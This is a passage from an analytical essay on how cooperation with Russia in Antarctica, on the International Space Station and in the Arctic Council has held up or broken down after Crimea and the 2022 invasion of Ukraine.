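The Berlin meeting went ahead with Russia taking part. Delegates from many countries reportedly walked out when the Russian representative spoke, but this did not change Russia's seat or the agenda. Delegates still discussed ordinary business, including Canada's application for consultative status. CCAMLR's membership stayed the same, and a Ukrainian official told Research Professional News that his country would take part "as usual".

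Cooperation between scientists seems to have suffered more than diplomacy. Poland's Antarctic station stopped working with Russians, and a Polish expedition replaced its chartered Russian ship with a Ukrainian one. In April 2022, the Antarctic governance specialist Alan Hemmings suggested in Axios' *Polar science threatens to crack under strain of Russia's war in Ukraine* that large research programmes might carry on, as the space station had. By the summer, he was telling Research Professional News that sanctions would make it increasingly difficult to work with Russians beyond a personal level. This is awkward for functionalists, who would expect trust to spread through these working contacts.

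The meetings have also kept producing decisions. The parties adopted measures in Milan in 2025, which the UK government presented to Parliament in *The Antarctic Treaty* (2026). In Hiroshima in May 2026, with all 29 consultative parties represented, they created two specially protected areas, revised the management plans of thirteen others and adopted a resolution on exchanging information. A new protected area in Collins Bay was a Ukrainian initiative, according to the Odessa Journal, and Russia evidently did not use its power to block it.

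Russia and China opposed a proposal to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species. Jiji Press reported in *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026) that an overwhelming majority supported the proposal. The parties agreed to keep monitoring the penguins instead.

### Applications for a vote

The war in Ukraine has most clearly affected who gets to vote. Belarus applied for consultative status, which carries a vote, in 2019 and Canada applied in 2021, but neither has it yet. According to Daily Maverick's *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty consultative meeting* (2026), Ukraine has blocked Belarus, which supports Russia's invasion, while Russia and China have blocked Canada.

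Officially, each application for consultative status depends on whether the applicant does enough science. In *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, Ferrada (2026) followed the two applications through successive meetings and found that they had become linked, so that opposition to one made opposition to the other more likely. The parties came close to admitting this in 2024, when they cited "current political circumstances" in their final report as a reason for failing to agree on Belarus's application. Ferrada regards this as the first time the official record showed the geopolitical context.

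At the Hiroshima meeting, Japan asked the parties to judge each application on its own merits rather than as a package. Ukraine supported the applications from Canada and Türkiye but asked for Belarus to wait. The parties approved none of the three.

The official objections have some basis. Canada has no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure, and much of Belarus's cooperation is with Russia. The treaty gives a station or an expedition as examples of substantial research, which leaves a lot of room for judgement, and a government that wants to punish an applicant's friends can usually find a scientific reason to object. That makes this kind of linkage hard to prove and hard to stop. The blockers also lose very little, since Canada can keep doing research and attending meetings without a vote. They might be more careful if blocking an applicant put their own safety at risk.

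Other complaints about Russia are harder to assess. Critics accuse it of using seismic surveys in the Southern Ocean to look for oil, but Russia says the surveys are scientific research. In 1991 the treaty countries agreed a protocol on environmental protection that bans mining but allows research on minerals. The same survey can be useful to both geologists and oil companies, and inspectors can't determine from a ship's equipment how its owner intends to use the data.

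Russia also reportedly detained a Ukrainian Antarctic scientist in 2025. If the reason was the scientist's Antarctic work, this would be a more serious intrusion of the wider conflict into Antarctic cooperation than any blocked application, because the treaty system relies on experts who can give unwelcome advice. Article VIII would not help, since it protects exchange scientists only while they are in Antarctica.

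### Marine reserves and krill

CCAMLR has a worse record than the treaty meetings. In 2009, its members promised a network of marine protected areas around Antarctica. They have since created two, according to a conservation coalition's statement in The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas*. The more recent one, in the Ross Sea, dates from 2016. The October 2026 meeting was the tenth in a row to end without creating another.

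The main proposal that year came from Argentina and Chile, whose territorial claims overlap. They want to protect 456,000 square kilometres off the Antarctic Peninsula, where krill fleets fish and penguins feed. UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules*, summarising a report by the environmental news site Mongabay, said that China and Russia had blocked the proposal again.

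The war in Ukraine doesn't explain this very well, given the dates. When the Taipei Times (2014) covered that year's meeting, campaigners were accusing China and Russia of blocking reserves, and supporters had been trying for four years. Both countries agreed to the Ross Sea reserve in 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea and while Western sanctions were in force. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Efforts to Expand Southern Ocean Protections Stall at CCAMLR* (2021) counted a fifth straight year without progress just before the full-scale invasion.

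Krill, the small crustaceans that much of the Antarctic food chain depends on, offer stronger evidence that wider political conflict has affected cooperation. Members renewed the existing krill rules in 2021, but by the end of 2024 they had let a rule lapse that spread the catch over several areas to stop boats from taking it all from the same feeding grounds. Daily Maverick quotes the minutes of the 2025 treaty meeting, in which several parties complained that China and Russia had blocked the measure and that the result was "the highest krill catch in the region for decades".

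Even here, money is a simpler explanation, and the dispute seems to be at least as much about krill as about Ukraine. The annual krill catch rose from about 126,000 tonnes in 2009 to the full limit of 620,000 tonnes in 2025, when Chinese boats took 37 per cent of it. Norway, which has the other big fleet and is no ally of Russia, proposed a higher limit in 2026.

Norway couldn't get consensus for its higher limit either. The fishery closed early in August 2025, which WWF-Australia (2025) said had never happened before, and again in August 2026. So the consensus rule protected the overall limit but not the rule that spread the catch. The limit stays in place until every country agrees to change it, whereas the rule that spread the catch had an expiry date, so a single country could block its renewal.

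Under consensus, a permanent rule is very hard to remove, while a temporary one gives every member a chance to demand something each time it comes up for renewal. Negotiators writing rules for rivals should probably give this more weight than speeches about the Antarctic spirit. In 2026, China proposed a reserve of its own in what it calls the Cosmonauts Sea. Supporters of the Peninsula plan were encouraged by this, and Infobae's *Termina sin acuerdo la reunión en Tasmania para ampliar la protección* (2026) reported that members would keep negotiating before the next meeting. But China also proposed allowing fishing in all reserves and limiting their size and duration. If reserves have to expire, any country that dislikes one can just wait for it to end.

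### Surviving by deciding less

The Antarctic system seems to survive by avoiding difficult decisions. The parties can still agree on management plans and information exchange, which require little sacrifice from any of them, but not on new voting members, large marine reserves or protection for the emperor penguin. ASOC's *ATCM 2026- Closing Press Release* (2026), from the same coalition of conservation groups, called the pace of decision-making "dangerously slow".

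Rivalry can't be the whole reason, because the system got more done during the Cold War. In twenty years, the treaty countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, concluded four major agreements. They agreed a convention on seals in 1972, the CCAMLR convention in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the minerals convention in 1988. They then abandoned the minerals convention before it took effect and replaced it with the mining ban.

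The number of countries that can block a proposal has grown from 12 to 29. Suppose each member has a 2 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others. A proposal would then pass about 78 per cent of the time with 12 members and about 56 per cent with 29. Real objections aren't independent, and the same two countries make many of them, so the growth in membership accounts for only part of the slowdown. China wasn't a party to the treaty until 1983, and it now has a fishing fleet to protect.

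How much the slowdown matters depends on the danger. The treaty was written to prevent things governments might do, such as building missile bases or seizing land. If the parties agree on nothing new for thirty years, the bans on those things still stand, so deadlock does little harm. But sea ice melts and fishing fleets grow whether or not the parties reach consensus, so a regime that can only preserve its existing rules falls behind.

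### Whether Antarctica has been worth a fight

No country has fought a war over Antarctica since the treaty was signed in 1959. Supporters take this as evidence that the treaty works, while sceptics reply that no country has wanted the territory enough to fight for it.

The sceptics have a good case. Most of the land is under thick ice, and nobody has found a way to mine it at a profit, so a mining ban required very little sacrifice. The one Antarctic resource that brings in serious money today is in the sea, where cooperation works worst. If cooperation weakens as the stakes rise, the treaty may deserve less credit than it usually gets.

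Antarctica's lack of wealth doesn't fully explain why it has stayed peaceful. The Peninsula was no richer in 1952 than it is now, yet a dispute over it led to machine-gun fire at Hope Bay that year. Countries often fight over worthless land because backing down would weaken their title to it or make them look weak. Article IV removed much of that motive, so Antarctica hasn't been worth a fight partly because the treaty reduced what a country could gain by winning one. In 1982, Britain and Argentina went to war over the Falkland Islands, which had about 1,800 inhabitants, but kept the peace on the Peninsula, which both also claimed.

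Ferrada thinks exceptionalism hasn't disappeared, but that Antarctica is clearly less insulated from world politics than its diplomats' language suggests. This seems right for the meetings, where governments have used their vetoes since 2022 to keep each other's friends out. The core of the treaty has held up better. The freeze on claims and the ban on military bases remain in force, and Russian stations are still open to American inspectors. If drilling for oil under the ice became cheap, claims would be valuable again, and that would test the treaty much more than either war has.

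## The International Space Station: mutual dependence in orbit

Russia and the United States keep cooperating on the International Space Station because each would lose a lot by leaving. This differs from the Antarctic Treaty, which reduced what a country could gain by breaking the peace.

The United States had been working on a space station with its allies since 1984, and they invited Russia to join only in December 1993. They did so for practical reasons rather than as a plan for peace. In WNYC's *Russia's war in Ukraine is threatening an outpost of cooperation in space*, the Georgia Tech scholar Mariel Borowitz said one reason was to keep Russian rocket scientists in work while their country was unstable, because they might otherwise have taken their skills to governments hostile to the United States. NASA also saved money by relying on Russian systems for some functions instead of building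 its own.

### Who supplies what

About 400 kilometres up, there is still enough air to slow the station down, so engines have to push it back up regularly. They also have to steady it when a spacecraft docks and move it out of the way of debris. According to NASA's *The International Space Station*, last updated in July 2024, the Russian segment and Russian cargo ships did all of this. American gyroscopes keep the station pointing the right way from day to day, but when they reach their limits, Russian thrusters have to take over.

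In return, the American segment sends electricity from its solar arrays to the Russian segment, and NASA's relay satellites carry most of the station's communications with the ground. Each segment has its own equipment for making oxygen and removing carbon dioxide. The two sets work differently, so a fault in one is unlikely to affect the other.

The crews are specialised too. Only American astronauts are trained to deal fully with a failure in the American segment, and only Russian cosmonauts with one in the Russian segment, so at least one person from each country always has to be aboard.

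### How a partner could leave

If Russia stopped raising the station's orbit, the orbit would take a year or slightly more to decay past the point of recovery, depending on solar activity, IEEE Spectrum estimated in *What Happens If Russia Abandons the International Space Station?* NASA would have that long to find another spacecraft that could dock in the right place and push the station higher. In 2024 the only American candidate was Northrop Grumman's Cygnus cargo ship, which could give a small push but needed Russian thrusters to control the station's orientation meanwhile.

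Splitting the station in two wouldn't help much. Its designers never meant it to be separated, and NASA lists the obstacles as the many connections inside and outside, the shared software, and the need to control the altitude and orientation of both halves. The Russian segment would lose its American electricity, and the American segment would lose its engines.

Legally, leaving the partnership is much easier. Fifteen governments signed the station's founding agreement in Washington in January 1998. The text, which the Dutch government printed as *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (Officiële bekendmakingen, 1998), gives the United States the lead in managing the station and setting overall safety requirements. But each partner keeps jurisdiction and control over the modules it registers and over its own nationals, so Russia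 never handed its engines to a joint authority.

The station agreement's withdrawal clause, as printed in JAXA's *Article 28 Withdrawal* (1998), lets any state leave on one year's written notice. The partners need only "endeavor to reach agreement" on the terms before then. This doesn't seem to support the space lawyer Joanne Gabrynowicz, who argued in Quartz's *How the ISS could stay in orbit without Russia* that a partner needs the others' consent to leave. If Canada leaves, it must give the United States whatever is needed to keep using the Canadian equipment. Russia has no such duty, so it could give notice and keep its modules. The notice period is about as long as the station could stay up without Russian engines.

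### Crimea and the trampoline

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. On 2 April, NASA told its staff to suspend contact with Russian government representatives, including visits, meetings, emails and video calls. *NASA Restricts Contacts with Russia Except for ISS* (2014) printed the order from a leaked email. The order exempted station operations and multilateral meetings outside Russia.

NASA's ban on contact with Russia exempted the station, which made up most of the agency's dealings with the country, according to CBS News' *Space station exempt from ban on NASA-Russia contact* (2014). The ban mostly affected smaller projects. Dreier (2014), in *How Does NASA's Ban on Russian Contact Affect Curiosity?*, asked what the ban meant for an instrument on NASA's Mars rover that Roscosmos had provided and Russian scientists ran.

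Washington had little choice about the exemption, because NASA had retired the space shuttle in 2011 and American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian Soyuz spacecraft. Much of NASA's public statement about the order dealt with this problem, and in it NASA blamed Congress for not providing enough money to develop American replacements.

Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister responsible for space, tried to exploit the United States' dependence on Russia to reach the station. He was under American sanctions himself, and at the end of April he suggested that the United States send its astronauts there with a trampoline. In May he said that Russia would reject an American request to keep operating the station after 2020, and would no longer sell RD-180 rocket engines for American military launches.

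Russia carried out none of these threats. Soyuz spacecraft kept taking Americans to the station, and in 2015 Russia agreed to stay until 2024. Over the next few years NASA booked seven more Soyuz seats and took options to buy another three. In 2016 Congress approved the purchase of 18 more RD-180 engines, although the rockets that used them also launched American spy satellites. Russia was earning money from the seats and the engines, so carrying out its threats would have cost it a lot.

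Judged by the four questions, cooperation on the station faced a shock and continued in full, and one side tried and failed to use it as leverage. But Russia may have benefited even though no threat succeeded. Nobody knows whether the United States would have exempted the station if it had owned a crew capsule in 2014.

### After the full-scale invasion

A much bigger shock came on 24 February 2022, when Russian troops entered Ukraine and President Biden announced sanctions that he said would degrade Russia's aerospace industry, including its space programme. Rogozin, by then head of Roscosmos, asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation. He also shared a video suggesting that the Russian segment could detach and leave an American astronaut behind. In April he explicitly linked cooperation to the wider dispute, saying that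 normal relations on the station could return only if the West lifted its sanctions.

The people who ran the station saw little of this in their work. Kathy Lueders, who headed human spaceflight at NASA, said in SpaceDaily's *NASA exploring ways to keep ISS afloat without Russian help* that operations were normal and that "at a working level" nothing suggested the Russians were less committed. The astronaut in the video, Mark Vande Hei, came home on a Soyuz in March as planned.

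In July, Roscosmos published photographs of its cosmonauts on the station holding the flags of the Russian-backed separatists in Luhansk and Donetsk, and NASA publicly rebuked it for using the station to support the war. About a week later, the two agencies signed the seat exchange. Later that month, Rogozin's successor, Yuri Borisov, told President Putin that Russia would leave the station after 2024, but didn't say how long after. In 2023, Russia committed to staying until 2028.

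The exchange, in which neither side pays, protects the station if an ordinary technical fault grounds either country's spacecraft. If only Americans flew on American spacecraft and only Russians on Soyuz, such a fault could leave one segment with nobody trained to run it. So NASA and Roscosmos made their crews more interdependent a few months into the war, while their governments were imposing sanctions on each other.

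### The projects that stopped

Other joint space projects with Russia ended. The European Space Agency (ESA) had built a Mars rover for the ExoMars programme, and it was due to launch on a Russian rocket in September 2022 and land on a Russian platform. ESA suspended the work that March and ended its cooperation with Roscosmos on the mission in July. Germany switched off its X-ray telescope on a Russian satellite.

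Russia also cut some ties itself, withdrawing its staff from Europe's spaceport in French Guiana, where Soyuz rockets had been launching European satellites since 2011. It was still helping to run the station, but it stopped selling rocket engines to the United States, including the ones for the Antares rocket, which carried Cygnus supply ships to the station.

| Project | Who stopped it in 2022 | Main cost of stopping |
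|---|---|---|
| Space station | Nobody | Loss of the station, perhaps within about a year |
| ExoMars rover | ESA | Delay until at least 2028 |
| German X-ray telescope | Germany | Lost observations |
| Soyuz from French Guiana | Russia | Delays for Europe, lost income for Russia |
| Engines for American rockets | Russia | Lost income for Russia, a new engine for Antares |

Most of these disruptions were bearable. *NASA works to maintain Russian cooperation in space* reported that United Launch Alliance, the company that used the RD-180, had enough engines in stock to last until its new rocket was ready. European satellites could wait or fly on another rocket, though some waited a long time.

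### Whether dependence explains the difference

Sunk cost is the easiest rival explanation to reject. Europe had spent years on its ExoMars rover, yet abandoned the launch six months before it was due. If past spending were enough to keep a project going, ExoMars should have continued too.

ExoMars is also hard to explain with a simple version of the dependence theory. ESA had no other way of getting its rover to Mars, so it depended on Russia about as heavily as NASA did. But a rover can sit in storage until someone builds a new lander, whereas the station needs constant propulsion and power, and losing them may destroy it. So dependence seems to matter when an interruption would do irreversible damage.

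Crew safety gave both agencies a strong reason to avoid a sudden break, and it is the main purpose of the seat exchange. It is a less convincing reason for staying in the partnership for more than four years, because everyone aboard has a seat on a docked spacecraft and could leave within hours. An empty station would still endanger people on the ground, since it weighs more than 400 tonnes, but that is a reason to plan its descent together, which the partners could have started in 2022.

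Prestige probably matters more than officials admit, especially in Moscow. When Borisov announced the departure, Russia had no other station to send cosmonauts to, and Russian analysts didn't expect it to build one soon. Leaving could have ended six decades of Russian human spaceflight, at least for a while. The United States faced a similar problem, because a 2017 law makes continuous human presence in low orbit national policy. But prestige alone doesn't sustain joint projects, as landing on Mars would have been prestigious too. Prestige made both governments want a station, and each needed the other to have one.

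This makes dependence the best single explanation, though there are too few projects to separate the causes cleanly. Dependence also explains why Rogozin's threats to leave failed. Such threats are useful to the side with less to lose, but Russia would have lost its own human spaceflight programme, so its threats were never very believable.

### After SpaceX

SpaceX began flying astronauts to the station in 2020, ending nine years in which NASA couldn't launch its own crews. If NASA's need for Soyuz had held the partnership together, it should have ended in 2022, when Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine caused a worse shock than the annexation of Crimea had in 2014 and NASA no longer needed Soyuz to reach the station. The partnership continued, which suggests that the station's reliance on Russian engines and American electricity mattered more than NASA's reliance on Soyuz seats.

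The terms of the partnership did change. NASA stopped paying Roscosmos for seats and the two agencies began trading them instead, so Roscosmos lost an important customer. Russia was also slower than the other partners to extend its commitment to the station. By 2023, Europe, Japan and Canada had agreed to take part through 2030, but Russia had agreed only through 2028. That may reflect Russia's plans for its own station as much as the lost income.

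NASA still wanted the Soyuz as a backup to SpaceX's Crew Dragon. Boeing's Starliner was supposed to give it a second American vehicle, but the capsule had thruster problems when it carried its first crew to the station in June 2024, and NASA brought it back without them. Without Soyuz, a fault in Crew Dragon would leave NASA with no way to send astronauts to the station.

In November 2025, the service platform under a launch pad at Baikonur fell into the flame trench during a Soyuz launch. Russia was using no other pad for flights to the station, so it could not send crews or cargo there until the pad was repaired. The next cosmonaut to reach the station, Andrei Fedyaev, flew on a Crew Dragon in February 2026 under the seat exchange. Roscosmos repaired the pad, and Soyuz crews were flying from Baikonur again by July.

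For those months the two countries' positions were the reverse of what they had been in 2014. There is no sign that Washington tried to get anything in return for Fedyaev's seat. It had a rather good opportunity to use the seat as leverage, but doing so would have risked leaving NASA without the Russian crew it needs to run the other half of the station.

NASA has been reducing its dependence on Russian engines. In September 2025, a SpaceX cargo ship with extra engines in its trunk began raising the station's orbit. According to an earlier version of NASA's guide, quoted by Futurism, Russian propulsion would also handle the station's final descent. NASA has since hired SpaceX to build a vehicle for that job.

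### The station in late 2026

In July 2026, at Baikonur, Roscosmos head Dmitry Bakanov told NASA's Jared Isaacman that Russia would continue ISS operations until 2030. They also extended the seat exchange to the same date, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026), and Bakanov said they would coordinate more closely to keep their satellites from colliding. EFE's *Rusia aprueba extender la explotación de su segmento en la EEI* (2026) reports that in September he told the Russian prime minister that the Americans had asked for the extra two years.

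The station's end date may move again. In October, First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said that Moscow was discussing 2032 with its partners, according to Kommersant's *МКС еще полетает*. NASA replied in November that it was still aiming for 2030 but saw no technical obstacle to operating the station for longer (*МКС могут использовать и после 2030 года* (2026)). Some of the station's equipment is newer than its age suggests. On 5 November, astronauts installed the last of eight extra solar arrays, which raised the power supply from about 160 to 215 kilowatts, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Ageing Space Station Gets a Major Power Boost* (2026).

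The most serious current dispute between the two agencies is about a leak. Since 2019, air has been escaping from a small tunnel at the back of the Russian segment. The tunnel leads to a docking port that matters to the whole station, because a cargo ship docked there can raise the station's orbit by pushing along its length. By early June 2026 the tunnel was losing about 900 grams of air a day. While two cosmonauts prepared for a repair that might have made the damage worse, NASA had the other five crew members, including Fedyaev, shelter in a Crew Dragon. Roscosmos then dropped the repair and applied more sealant.

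The agencies still disagree about how dangerous the leak is. The war doesn't appear to have caused this disagreement, but the founding agreement makes it hard to settle, since NASA is responsible for overall safety and Russia controls the leaking module. Anonymous NASA officials quoted by Ars Technica and cited by Kommersant said Russia plans to close the tunnel to crews and keep using the port for its engines, though neither agency has announced this.

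Mutual dependence forces each partner to accept risks that the other manages, and those risks grow as the hardware ages. *ASAP Worries About ISS, GAO Wonders What Comes Next* reports that NASA's safety advisers called the remaining margin for managing the station's risks "alarming".

Ending the station safely will also take both countries. Under NASA's plan, according to Congress's auditor (GAO, 2026), air drag and manoeuvres by the Russian segment will lower the orbit from early or mid-2028. SpaceX's vehicle will launch in mid-2029 and push the station into a remote part of the ocean at the end of 2030 or early in 2031. NASA will decide in 2027 whether to keep to this schedule. Russia's earlier commitment would have allowed it to leave in 2028, when the descent had barely begun. NASA's inspector general had pointed out in 2024 that the plan needed Russia to stay to the end, according to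 *NASA IG Worries About Lack of Redundancy for ISS Operations*.

Neither country plans to depend on the other again. Russia wants to launch the first module of its own station in 2028, and Roscosmos puts the project's total cost at almost 610 billion roubles. NASA hopes to buy services from private American stations and is also considering owning one. Isaacman said the July talks had touched on technical standards that both countries could use on their future stations, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). Common standards might let one station help another in an emergency, but they wouldn't stop either government from ending cooperation. The mutual dependence that protects cooperation on the ISS will last only as long as the station does, whereas the freeze on claims in Antarctica has no expiry date.

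### Why China was left out

In 2011, the year NASA became wholly dependent on Russia for crew transport, Congress barred it from most work with China. The Wolf Amendment forbids NASA to spend money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorises the work or the FBI helps to certify it. The certificate must confirm that the work won't pass on sensitive technology or knowingly involve officials responsible for human rights abuses. Congress has kept renewing the ban in NASA's annual budget.

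China had been interested in the station, according to *Politics of the International Space Station*. China instead built its own, Tiangong, and launched the first module in 2021.

NASA kept its work with Russia separate from the wider conflict, but let that conflict prevent most of its work with China. Wolf and his supporters worried about espionage and the theft of technology. Those worries had some basis, since a rocket that carries astronauts has a lot in common with a missile, but they applied equally to Russia, which also had missiles and spies. A more important difference between the two cases is that in 2011 a ban on working with Russia would have kept NASA's astronauts on the ground, while a ban on working with China interrupted almost nothing.

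The ban still allows some useful contact. In 2021, NASA and China exchanged data about their spacecraft orbiting Mars so that the spacecraft wouldn't collide. Exchanges like this require very little trust and no shared hardware, and either side can end them at any time.

The United States and Russia came to depend on each other in orbit in the 1990s, when relations were good, and that dependence kept them cooperating after relations soured. By the time Washington saw China as its main rival in space, the United States and China did not depend on each other for anything in orbit, and US law made it very hard to build anything together.

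## The Arctic Council: military security left off the agenda

On 19 September 1996, the eight states with territory in the Arctic founded the Arctic Council, a forum for working together on the region's environment and development. Its members are Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States. They tried to protect the Council from their other quarrels by agreeing not to discuss military matters there. Unlike the states that cooperate in Antarctica and in orbit, they had no serious territorial dispute to freeze or shared space station to keep running.

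The Council carried on almost unchanged after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. But a week after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the other seven members stopped attending, and the Council's senior officials still weren't meeting in September 2026.

### A forum without a treaty

The founders signed a declaration rather than a treaty. The *Declaration on the Establishment of the Arctic Council* (Global Affairs Canada, 1996) is soft law, meaning that it sets out commitments that don't bind the governments under international law. The Council normally meets every two years, and its senior officials meet more often. Members take turns as host, and every decision needs the consensus of all eight.

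The Arctic Council's rule on defence is a single footnote in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Declaration on the Establishment of the Arctic Council*: "The Arctic Council should not deal with matters related to military security".

Indigenous organisations take part in the Council as Permanent Participants. There were three at the start, representing the Inuit, the Saami and the peoples of the Russian North, and there are now six. The member states must consult them fully, but only the states can block a decision. Governments might have found this arrangement harder to accept in a formal treaty organisation.

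Six working groups of experts do most of the practical work, on subjects such as pollution, wildlife and emergency response. The eight states have also used the Council to negotiate three binding agreements among themselves, on search and rescue, oil pollution and scientific cooperation (Balton and Haig, 2026, *Revitalizing the Arctic Council*).

The footnote keeps military disputes from disrupting meetings on other subjects, such as seabird conservation. But it only limits what members discuss when they meet, and nothing in the declaration obliges them to attend.

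### After Crimea

The annexation of Crimea was a fairly demanding test because Western governments aimed part of their response at the Arctic. They barred their companies from supplying offshore oil projects in the Russian Arctic, which forced Exxon to cancel a joint venture with the Russian company Rosneft. They also suspended most military cooperation in the region.

Russian delegates kept attending the Council's meetings of senior officials. Russia could have blocked new work, but it agreed to a task force on marine cooperation in 2015 and joined the ministerial declarations of 2015 and 2017. Practical help also continued, as when Russian officials asked the US Coast Guard for assistance after a South Korean trawler sank in Russia's search and rescue zone in December 2014.

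The scientific cooperation agreement that the eight states signed in 2017 is the best evidence that the Council passed this test. A task force co-chaired by the United States and Russia had been working on it since 2013 and kept meeting throughout the crisis. But the terms weren't very demanding, since the parties promised "best efforts" and made everything subject to available resources. The most specific part lists the areas the agreement covers, which are the eight states' own land and waters.

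*Can the Arctic Council bring East and West together again?* (Ophaug 2026) quotes David Balton, who used to represent the United States at the Council, as saying that the United States and Russia led all three binding agreements when they "had problems with each other". That is certainly true of the science agreement, but the states signed the other two in 2011 and 2013, before Russia annexed Crimea, when the problems were much smaller.

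By the end of the decade, many people who studied the region believed in an "Arctic exceptionalism" much like the Antarctic kind.

### Byers's eight reasons

In 2019, the Canadian legal scholar Michael Byers tried to explain why most cooperation with Russia had survived Crimea both in the Arctic and in space. He found eight things that the two regions had in common:

- Both are remote and harsh, so states save money by sharing the work.
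- States send military traffic through both and watch each other from them, but they hardly prepare to fight there.
- Both have problems that no state can solve alone, such as pollution in the Arctic and debris in orbit.
- States want rules in both, because operating without rules is risky and expensive.
- States take decisions by consensus, so a powerful country can always protect its core interests.
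- States rely on soft law, which lets them work with rivals they distrust without making firm commitments to them.
- Both show "complex interdependence", a term from the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. It describes relationships with so many issues, agencies and contacts that a break in one needn't spread to the rest.
- The United States and Russia both wanted to limit China's role.

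Byers thought that resilient cooperation required only one of these, complex interdependence. He also concluded that the more states need to cooperate on something, and the more used to it they become, the better their cooperation will withstand a breakdown elsewhere.

He allowed that a deep enough rupture in world politics could end it, but he was thinking of runaway climate change or space debris. His general conclusion also combines two causes, need and habit. In 2019 it was hard to tell which mattered more, because both seemed strong in the Council and the space station.

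### The pause of 2022

At the beginning of 2022, the working groups had almost 130 projects under way and Russia held the Council's rotating chairmanship. On 3 March, a week into the invasion of Ukraine, the other seven members issued the *Joint statement on Arctic Council cooperation following Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* (Global Affairs Canada, 2022). They said they would not travel to Russia for meetings and were "temporarily pausing participation in all meetings of the Council and its subsidiary bodies".

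The seven could do this without putting military security on the agenda. They said that Russia had violated sovereignty and territorial integrity, and that these principles had long underpinned the Council's work, though the Ottawa Declaration mentions neither. The ban on discussing military security did little to protect the Council's work from governments that objected to meeting Russia at all.

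The other seven members couldn't suspend Russia because it could have blocked the decision, so each withdrew its own delegates. This was a limited form of linkage, since they made their participation depend on what Russia had done in Ukraine but didn't offer to return in exchange for a ceasefire or anything else. Russia replied that the Council should be kept separate from tensions elsewhere, and continued its chairmanship programme at home.

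On 8 June 2022, the seven members other than Russia announced that they would resume projects in which Russia took no part (Global Affairs Canada, *Joint statement on limited resumption of Arctic Council cooperation*, 2022). All eight members had approved these projects in Reykjavik in 2021, so Russia had agreed to the work, but not to being left out of the Council while it went on.

### A slow return

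Norway took over the chairmanship on 11 May 2023, in the second year of the war. All eight members accepted the handover. In the Arctic Council's text on it, they kept the Reykjavik plans, which were made before the war, as the basis for their work until 2025.

Norway's first achievement was a set of guidelines for restarting the working groups. The states and the Indigenous organisations agreed to them on 29 August 2023, according to Radio Canada International's *Arctic Council charting way forward to resume work says Norwegian SAO* (2023). Arctic Portal reported that for the next six months the groups worked only by written procedure, approving proposals without meeting. In February 2024, all eight states agreed to let the groups meet online. The Council's 38 observers could join these meetings again, but senior officials still couldn't hold their own meetings, according to High North News.

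Russia had been applying some pressure. On 14 February 2024, two weeks before the Council announced the online meetings, Russia suspended its annual payments until "real work" resumed with all the members, according to the Belfer Center's *The Future of Arctic Council Innovation*. Russian media reported that month that Moscow hadn't ruled out leaving. The pressure may have helped bring about the restart, although Radio Canada International's *Arctic Council resumes working group meetings, held virtually* attributes it to months of preparation. Either way, Russia was asking for more Arctic cooperation rather than using the Council to get something in Ukraine.

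Denmark took the chair on 12 May 2025, and the Council then announced its first new projects since February 2022. But its experts could still meet only online, which had "greatly hampered" project work, according to the Belfer Center paper by Balton and Haig.

### The Council at thirty

Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom, runs the chairmanship on the kingdom's behalf. *Greenland reflects on 30 years shaping Arctic cooperation* (Ophaug, 2026) reports that its foreign minister, Múte Bourup Egede, is the chair.

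Little else has changed since Norway chaired the Council. Russia's ambassador to Denmark, Vladimir Barbin, told the Russian broadcaster RTVI that Russian experts were taking part by video and might eventually meet their colleagues in person, but that higher-level meetings were practically ruled out. In September 2026, a Russian foreign ministry official, Vladislav Maslennikov, said much the same in Sputnik's *West's Actions Seriously Harm Arctic Council* (2026). He added that the Council's tool for supporting projects was idle.

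The basic facts aren't in much dispute, although Sputnik is Russian state media and Maslennikov had an obvious interest in blaming the West. In *Arctic Technical Cooperation Amid Geopolitical Fragmentation*, a June report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Conway (2026) also found that the working groups were meeting only online. For the Council's thirtieth anniversary, Kommersant described it as largely frozen, though it had once been seen as the Arctic's "shadow government".

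President Trump has repeatedly threatened to annex Canada, a fellow Council member, and Greenland, which is part of another member, the Kingdom of Denmark. Conway notes that Canada and the Nordic states have drawn closer together in response. When European Union representatives discussed Arctic security in Finland in September 2026, they covered the American claims on Greenland as well as Russian and Chinese military activity, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Brüssel* (2026).

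These threats have had no clear effect on the Council itself. They can't have caused the freeze, which began in 2022, when Joe Biden was president, and both Kommersant and Maslennikov blamed it on the Western members' refusal to work with Russia. Washington may even want the Council to do more. Sputnik's *Arctic Council Not Returning to Full-Scale Work Yet* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in January 2026 that the United States was interested in resuming consultations there, though Lavrov isn't a neutral witness either.

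The dispute could still make a full return more awkward. In 2022, the seven cited territorial integrity to justify their pause. They would have trouble applying that principle to Russia if one of them kept claiming territory belonging to the member in the chair, even though a threat isn't an invasion.

### Do treaties last better than soft law?

Byers counted soft law among the reasons for the Council's resilience. But in 2023, two other legal scholars, Timo Koivurova and Akiho Shibata, proposed that treaty-based cooperation should withstand a crisis like the invasion better than cooperation based on soft law.

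Their argument starts from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for ending or suspending treaties. Governments can suspend a treaty with another party if its terms allow this or if everyone consents. Otherwise, they generally need to show a material breach, meaning that the other side has repudiated that treaty or violated something essential to it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, for example, violated the ban on aggression but did not breach an agreement on polar bears. These conditions don't apply to soft law, which isn't legally binding.

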